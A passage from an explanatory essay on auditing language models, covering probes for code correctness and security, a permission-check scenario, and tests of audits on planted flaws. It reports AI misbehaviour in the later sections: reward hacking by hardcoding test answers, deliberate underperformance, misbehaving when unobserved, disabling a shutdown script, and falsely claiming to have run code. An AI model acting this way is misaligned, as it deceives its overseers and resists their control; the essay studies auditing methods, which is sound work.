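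One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from position 0. For the list 3, 4, 5, the answer is 8. The failed attempt reads like good code, but it used the odd positions instead and would return 0.

The researchers varied how they calculated the direction, where they read the activations, how they worded the prompts, which tasks they used to fit the direction and which they used to test it. With four models, this made 576 combinations. Only one choice, using the difference-of-means direction, was generally better on both sets of test tasks.

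The best place to read the activations depended on the tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use external software libraries. In one set-up, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71 to 77% accuracy on these tasks, depending on the model, while using only the last token (a word or piece of a word) gave 48 to 54%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 self-contained problems, the last token did better, with 65 to 75% accuracy compared with 50 to 64% for averaging. An auditor who tried only one of these methods could badly underestimate what a model represents.

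Directions also worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% when the researchers fitted the direction to other BigCodeBench tasks, but 35% or 22% when they fitted it to tasks from elsewhere. On HumanEval, average accuracy fell from 50% to 43% or 42%.

### Why cleaner pairs did not help

The correct and failed programs in these pairs differed in many ways besides the fault, such as structure and variable names. Ribeiro and colleagues expected that removing those differences would give a better direction. They took correct solutions and inserted one small fault in each, for example by changing "equal" to "not equal" or deleting a statement. They kept only the altered programs that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

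The table compares directions fitted to these artificial pairs with directions fitted to the original failed attempts. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Tasks | Artificial pairs: separating new pairs of the same kind | Artificial pairs: choosing among four real candidates | Failed attempts: choosing among four real candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
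| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction that separated the artificial pairs well did slightly worse than guessing on real candidates, partly because the layer that worked best for the artificial pairs worked poorly for real programs. Choosing the layer with real candidates raised accuracy to 32.9%, but even the best layer in hindsight reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction fitted to failed attempts. Having a language model rewrite the faulty programs in a different style while keeping the fault made almost no difference.

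Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that the damage can make the code inconsistent. About 31% of the faults they generated for BigCodeBench were deleted statements, and a deletion can leave a program using a variable it never set. A direction that detects such inconsistencies would separate the artificial pairs but miss the failed attempt at adding up the list, which is internally consistent.

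The same thing could happen with the patient notes about flights and plaster casts. Holding back some families wouldn't reveal it, because the same kind of editing produced them all. The auditor therefore needs to test on unedited patient messages and use a separate batch of them to choose the layer.

Edited pairs are still the clearest way to test whether one fact changes a model's answer, and a narrow distinction may transfer better than correctness, which covers many unrelated faults. But separating such pairs is weak evidence of a general concept. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses this evidence to conclude that the model has an internal representation of secure code. Its pairs were meant to differ only in security and they separated well, but so did the artificial pairs on BigCodeBench.

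### Wrong programs and hard problems

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features that predict whether Gemma 2 2B will solve a basic Python problem. They scored the features by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong programs that the feature flags):

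F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best feature for predicting errors had an F1 of 0.821 (precision 0.703, recall 0.985), while the best feature for predicting correct code had an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correct code.

The difference probably comes from how often the model failed. Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a detector that flagged every program as incorrect would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.82. The error feature did no better than that. The feature for correct code looks worse, but it did slightly better than calling every program correct, which would give an F1 of 0.46. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6. The researchers read the activations before the model had written any code, so neither feature could have detected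 a fault in the program. At most, the features predicted which problems the model would fail.

These predictions show only that some information was present. To test whether the model uses such information, the researchers amplified a different feature, which fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or about 28 fixed and 44 broken per 1,000 programs. Removing the feature broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature. The model does depend on the feature, but without it the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not.

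*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) shows how easily a signal for hard problems can be mistaken for a signal for wrong programs. Two larger open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote several solutions to each problem and judged them. Predictors fitted in one programming language and tested in another had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among solutions to the same problem. Much of the apparent success came from recognising problems that the model tended to fail. Scenario families avoid this by comparing versions of one case.

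Campos and colleagues also tested what a model uses to judge a program, and found a few directions in its activations that controlled its yes-or-no verdict. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the activations along these directions from one run to another produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time. But in a new programming language, a probe on these directions was no better than a probe on random directions at predicting whether the verdict was right, so an auditor can find what controls a model's verdict without knowing whether the verdict is right.

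### Finding and avoiding vulnerable code

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) traces how Gemma 2 2B classifies 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable to attack. It focuses on attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The heads whose activity differed most between safe and vulnerable functions were more active on the safe ones. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors" and argue that the model labels code vulnerable when it finds no familiar sign of safety, such as a check on the length of an input.

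They ablated parts of the model to test whether it uses them, but only on functions it had classified correctly. Replacing layer 11's activations with their average cut the detection of vulnerable functions from 100% to 6%, so the model depends on that layer. The evidence for safety detectors is weaker. If a head detects safety, removing it should make the model raise more false alarms. When the researchers removed one of their five top-ranked heads, the model still recognised 95.1% of safe functions but caught only 61.5% of vulnerable ones. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the model treats code as vulnerable or safe by default. It does raise the possibility that an attacker could fool the model by adding irrelevant checks, which is worth auditing.

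In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that probes can read from it. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama 3.1 8B, covering five types of weakness. At the best layer for each type, probes distinguished safe from vulnerable code with 71 to 87% accuracy. For each type, they then removed the 256 attention heads with the best probe scores, one at a time. A head's probe score had almost no correlation with how much removing it affected the model's preference for safe code. An auditor who examined only the ten heads with the best probe scores would have missed the most influential head for all five types.

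They also pushed the activations of influential heads towards safety and correctness while the model wrote code. For programs that load data in a way that could let an attacker run commands, the share with a detectable vulnerability fell from 64.7% to 0%, and the share judged correct rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. This type had only 51 test questions, and the researchers chose the settings on those same questions. With settings chosen on separate data, the method still beat the unmodified model on four of the five types. It did worst on programs that attackers can trick into opening the wrong files, where even the best settings reduced the share with vulnerabilities only from 32.9% to 30.0%, and the share judged correct fell from 72.9% to 61.4%.

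Yan and Yao found that steering worked better for weaknesses whose training pairs involved broader rewrites, and they suggest that minimal edits produce directions tied to surface details. Their finding is consistent with the failure of the artificial pairs, but it rests on only five data points. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests whether probes can predict from a model's activations, before it writes anything, that a slightly reworded prompt will lead to insecure code. This method tests only whether the information is present in the activations.

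### A missing permission check

None of these studies tests whether a model understands who may do what. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, point out that permission is a relation between a user and a thing, whereas many other security flaws involve dangerous data flowing to the wrong place. An auditor could test for this relation with the invoice function:

```python
def check_owner(user, invoice):
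    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        raise Forbidden()

def send_copy(user, invoice):
    check_owner(user, invoice)
    email(user.address, invoice)
```

If the user doesn't own the invoice, `raise Forbidden()` stops the program before it sends the email. The auditor writes four versions of the code and asks the model whether a logged-in user can obtain another customer's invoice.

| Version | Code | Correct answer | Signal for protection | Signal for the name | Signal for any comparison of owners |
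|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real** | As above | No | High | High | High |
| **Name only** | `check_owner` records both ID numbers in a log and does nothing else | Yes | Low | High | Low |
| **Late** | `send_copy` sends the email and then calls `check_owner` | Yes | Low | High | High |
| **Plain name** | As above, but the name of `check_owner` is `step_two` | No | High | Low | High |

The real and late versions contain the same words, so a simple text baseline can't tell them apart. For the patching test, the auditor copies the signal for protection from the plain-name version into the name-only version. The model's answer should move from yes towards no. A reassuring name can't be the cause, because the plain-name version doesn't have one. She also asks whether customers can obtain their own invoices. That answer should stay at yes. If it changes, the patch may be making the model more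 likely to say no to any question.

A reviewer can improve the scenarios. If the function deleted invoices instead of emailing them, she might object that a late check could still protect the invoice, because many web systems undo database changes when a request ends in an error, whereas a sent email can't be undone. She might also suggest a fifth version, in which the function compares the invoice's owner with an ID number sent by the user's browser, so an attacker could pass the check by sending the owner's number. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such flaws, likewise stresses that an analysis must establish whose value the program is checking.

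### What running the code can settle

The auditor can confirm the four answers by creating accounts for Ana and Ben and having Ben request Ana's invoice. Ben receives it in the name-only and late versions but not in the other two. The test must look for the email itself, because in the late version Ben gets an error message as well as the invoice. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) also notes that a test that looks for crashes or error codes would miss flaws that break only an application's own rules. A second test should confirm that Ana can still get her own invoice.

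Neither test shows whether Ben should have access; he might be Ana's accountant. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines such a flaw as a request that the code allows but the intended policy would deny. Tests can check what the code does, but developers rarely write the policy down, and the same access can be a flaw in one application and legitimate in another. If accountants may see their clients' invoices, the real version is too strict, and only somebody who knows the business can tell. The auditor should state the policy in the scenario unless she wants to test whether the model can infer it.

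The reviewer also knows where else to look for the same flaw. Adding a check to `send_copy` fixes that function, but a separate download page may expose the same invoices. Tests find such gaps only if somebody thinks to make the right request. Liu and colleagues describe a model-written repair for one published flaw that happened to fix another, which had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

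After testing the invoice families, the auditor should try the signal on real code. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published permission flaws and their developers' fixes, and gave their tool full credit only if it flagged the flawed version and not the fixed one. The tool flagged 19 of the flawed versions but earned full credit for only 17, because it also flagged two of the fixes. The same rule would suit an audit, because a model that treats all code as flawed would otherwise score well. The auditor should also add unrelated functions by other programmers, because a fix may change only a line or two.

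Another drawback of published flaws is that a model may remember them. While testing Graylog, a program for managing logs, one AI agent wrote that it was looking at known Graylog vulnerabilities. *Discovery or Memorization?* reports that the discovery rate for that flaw fell by 40% when such recognition was controlled for. Private code that a reviewer already knows well would make a better final test, because she can supply the policy and the model is less likely to have seen the answer.

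## Checking whether the audit itself can be trusted

An audit can miss a shortcut that a model relies on, or raise a false alarm about a model that reasons soundly. Auditors can't count these errors on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain how it reasons. They should therefore test the audit on models with known flaws before a hospital or law firm relies on it.

### Planted flaws and sound models

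A planted flaw is a defect that researchers train into a model to test whether an audit finds it. To test the courier audit, a researcher could train two copies of an open model on the same cases. The flawed copy would learn answers that follow the label in the contract, and the sound copy would learn answers that follow the company's control over the work. An auditor would then audit both without knowing which is which. The sound copy is essential because it would expose an audit that catches the flaw only by failing every model.

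In an early exercise, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams of researchers investigated a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The exercise didn't test for false alarms because it included no sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were sound, but the team trained them to have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

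A second team had 160 person-hours to find the flawed models, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It caught one of the two flawed models but also flagged all three sound ones, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The probes did point to one flawed model, but the quirks also triggered them. A courier audit needs similar decoys, such as a sound model that always quotes the contract's label before deciding the case on the company's control.

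Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models, counting a practice round, were too few to estimate error rates. If an audit caught eight of ten flawed models, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. One false alarm among ten sound models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 2% to 40%.

### AuditBench

Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. One version in each pair had stronger training against admitting to it.

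The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that examined or changed activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

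Useful evidence often failed to lead the investigator to the right conclusion. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools created false leads. When researchers pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The investigator also left tools unused, including plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

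A probe's AUC therefore doesn't measure how accurate an audit is. A fair test must include whoever interprets the probe and decides what to do next. Turning evidence into a hypothesis should be easier in an expert-built audit, because a lawyer has already named the shortcut to look for. But an auditor who searches SAE features for shortcuts nobody has named faces much the same difficulty as the investigator in AuditBench. An investigator more capable than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the tools.

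AuditBench can't measure false alarms on sound models, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a hospital would have little use for a report listing ten possible shortcuts if nine were wrong.

Researchers should also confirm that a planted flaw is really there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen did. In the courier test, the researcher should first confirm that the flawed copy misclassifies couriers whose contracts carry the wrong label. Otherwise she might blame the audit for missing a flaw the model doesn't have.

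Results on planted flaws may not apply to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find. Taylor and colleagues suspect that deliberately trained underperformance may be harder to find than accidental underperformance. An auditor can also test the audit on natural flaws already found by other means, such as Qwen3.6-35B's tendency to claim that it has run code when it hasn't.

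### Pando and misleading explanations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when methods that examine a model's internals work better than questioning it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts, such as buying a red car only if it has more than 200 horsepower.

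A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third weren't trained to explain them. The rest learned to give confident explanations based on facts the rule didn't use, such as the car's brand and age.

An investigator model received ten of the audited model's decisions and proposed a rule, which another model applied to 90 new cases. In some trials, the investigator also received the audited model's explanations or the output of one internal method. In each table cell, the first figure is how often the predictions matched the audited model's decisions, and the second is an F1 score, out of 100, for naming the facts that the rule used.

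| Information for the investigator | Truthful explanations | No training in explanation | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% / 60.1 | 75.0% / 61.6 | 75.0% / 64.2 |
| Decisions and explanations | 81.8% / 80.5 | 76.4% / 65.7 | 73.1% / 56.2 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% / 75.7 | 79.7% / 78.4 | 78.7% / 75.6 |
| Decisions and SAE features | 72.0% / 58.2 | 74.9% / 63.2 | 74.9% / 64.7 |
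| Decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% / 57.0 | 73.3% / 60.2 | 75.5% / 65.6 |

Truthful explanations helped more than any internal method. Misleading explanations made the investigator worse at naming the facts than it was when it saw only the decisions. When explanations were misleading, the best method was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to an answer. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

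Relevance patching is a gradient-based method, meaning that it measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the input. In a further analysis, gradient-based methods distinguished the facts that a rule used from the others with an AUC above 0.79. SAE features did no better than chance, because they captured what was in the input but not what the decision depended on.

Predictions of the models' decisions improved by only about 4 to 5 points when explanations were absent or misleading. A program that searched for simple rules consistent with the ten decisions, without access to the model's internals, predicted misleading models almost as well as relevance patching (78.5% against 78.7%). The program had an advantage because it was given the form of the rules, but it was less accurate at naming the facts (70.7 against 75.6). Naming the facts matters more for an audit, because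 the auditor wants to know whether the model relies on the fact experts consider decisive.

Pando probably understates what questioning can achieve. Its investigator saw ten random decisions, but an auditor with a scenario family can change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes. Its main comparison also left out probes trained to detect a distinction an expert has named.

### Cheaper audits

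An internal audit takes weeks of researchers' time and requires access to activations, so it should have to outperform less demanding methods. To test this, an auditor can give several teams the same flawed and sound models and the same number of hours. One group of experts reads only the models' answers, another also reads their written reasoning, and a third team runs a behavioural test on the scenario families. This comparison extends Barez's error-detection measure from single predictions to whole models.

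With the courier models, lawyers who read answers to ordinary cases would probably miss the flaw, since most contracts carry the right label. Lawyers who also read the model's reasoning would find the flaw if the model wrote that the label settled the matter, but it might write about control and still decide by the label. The behavioural test would reveal the flaw in an afternoon, because the flawed model's answer would change with the label, so an internal audit has to find something this test misses.

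In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for trying the simplest methods first. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers settled the question without examining any activations. They added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

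The argument for internal methods is strongest when the auditor doesn't know what will trigger a fault, or when the model's stated reasons are unreliable. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack couldn't distinguish these models from sound controls. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's parameters, often about 5%, on blatant examples of the fault, and the flawed models learned the fault faster than the controls. This method changes a model's weights rather than reading its activations, but it still requires more access than a chat window provides. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on tests it recognised, but misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers suppressed that recognition internally.

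The auditor should therefore run the behavioural test first. If the model fails, the auditor already has a finding, and internal methods can help explain it. If the model passes, internal methods are worth using only if they predict something new. Suppose the signal for a company's control is strong when a manager gives orders but weak when an app penalises couriers for refusing jobs. The auditor could predict that the model will misclassify couriers who work through such apps, then write new cases to test this. If a colleague who saw only the behavioural results predicts the failures equally well, the internal methods have added nothing.

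### When the audit misreads the field

An audit can also raise false alarms because its designers misunderstand how experts work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited written solutions to hard science questions to find out how often models reached the correct answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. On a set of questions that tested recall, an uncalibrated version of their audit flagged 75.5% of the solutions as shortcuts, even though retrieving the answer from memory was the proper method, as it is for the question of which base pairs with adenine. The same mistake could occur in an interpretability audit, which examines activations instead of written solutions.

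The first auditor was a language model whose instructions a computer scientist had refined. Experts with PhDs then labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without seeing its verdicts. They confirmed 67 of its 107 flags, including 76.5% of those in mathematics but only 46.4% of those in chemistry. The auditor had mistaken some standard approximations for ways of avoiding the problem, and some complete lists of cases for brute-force searches. About 3% of the questions were defective, and two of these led to false alarms because a model's failed attempts at an impossible problem looked like cheating.

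The same technique can be sound in one answer and a shortcut in another. A chemist identifying an unknown salt can reasonably test candidate compounds if she has first used the data to narrow them down. One model instead recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it had the right proportion of metal, and never checked similar compounds.

The auditor also missed shortcuts by accepting claims it should have checked. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive search had shown a number to be prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

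Ren and colleagues used 180 of the experts' labels to revise the instructions and replaced the single auditor with a panel of models. The share of sound solutions wrongly flagged fell only from 21% to 17%, and the share of shortcuts missed went from 37% to 39%. Some of these errors may be the experts', since only one expert labelled each solution. Still, the result suggests that consulting experts after designing an audit may not correct it.

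Experts who didn't help design the audit can reveal such misreadings through a blinded review of flagged and unflagged cases. The auditor should also include questions for which the supposed shortcut is the right method. For example, she could ask the courier model what the contract calls the worker. The model should use the label to answer, so an audit that flags this is detecting any use of the label, not just misuse.

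### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate audit can produce mostly false alarms if flaws are uncommon. Suppose an audit catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If a regulator applies it to 1,000 models and 100 of them are flawed, it will catch 80 flawed models and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 sound ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

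If half of the models were flawed, 89% of the same audit's alarms would be correct. The auditor usually has to guess how common flaws are, so she should report this percentage for several plausible rates.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the auditor estimated it from one false alarm among ten sound models, the true rate could be 2% or 40%. If 10% of models are flawed, over 80% of alarms could be correct at the 2% rate, but under 20% at the 40% rate.

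A second audit can help. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, both would flag 64 of the 100 flawed models and 9 of the 900 sound ones, so 88% of the models flagged by both would be flawed. But two audits that share scenarios and experts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use a new team and new cases.

A pass can also be wrong. The audit would pass 830 of the 1,000 models, including 20 flawed ones, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 2.4%. That may be low enough for a tool that drafts letters, but not for one that decides which patients to send home.

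### What to report and what a pass permits

Readers can judge a verdict only if the auditor publishes enough to check it. A report should include:

- the claim, the pass mark and the date on which the auditor recorded them
- the exact version of the model, and what access the auditor had
- how she chose the experts, how often they disagreed, and what they disagreed about
- the number of scenario families, with results for each kind of case and the reason for every exclusion
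- the results of the text baseline, the random controls and the cheaper audits
- misses and false alarms on planted flaws and sound models, with the number of each
- the tests that failed or were inconclusive

If publishing the scenarios would let developers train on them, the auditor can release a few examples and let an independent reviewer see the rest. Sanchez and Yu's standard reporting card for interpretation methods could be a starting point. But Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. An auditor could complete every item on this list and still investigate the wrong question.

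The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some of these details for its tests of whether models undermine human control. It specifies 20 runs for each of 16 scenarios, four reasons for excluding a run, and the score that counts as a clear violation. It also explains that a result of zero was misleading for several models, which never tried to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown only because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A courier model that overlooked the sentence containing the label would likewise appear not to rely on labels.

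A careful verdict on the courier model might read: "In 30 of 40 test families about British couriers, a signal for the company's control behaved as predicted, and changing it shifted the answer. The audit found no sign that this version relies on the contract's label. It caught 16 of 20 models with that flaw and wrongly failed 2 of 20 sound ones." The law firm couldn't conclude from this that the model reasons like a lawyer, has no other shortcuts, or handles American couriers correctly.

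A failure can support a firmer conclusion than a pass, because one well-tested shortcut is enough to show a fault, while no set of scenarios can rule out every shortcut. In a companion to its essay, Google DeepMind's team similarly recommends using interpretability for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If changing the label repeatedly reverses the model's answer where lawyers agree that it shouldn't, the auditor can conclude that the model relies on the label in such cases, but not that all its employment advice is wrong.

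If the developer retrains the model, or a court changes how it treats substitution clauses, the auditor should also withdraw a passing verdict until she has repeated the relevant tests.
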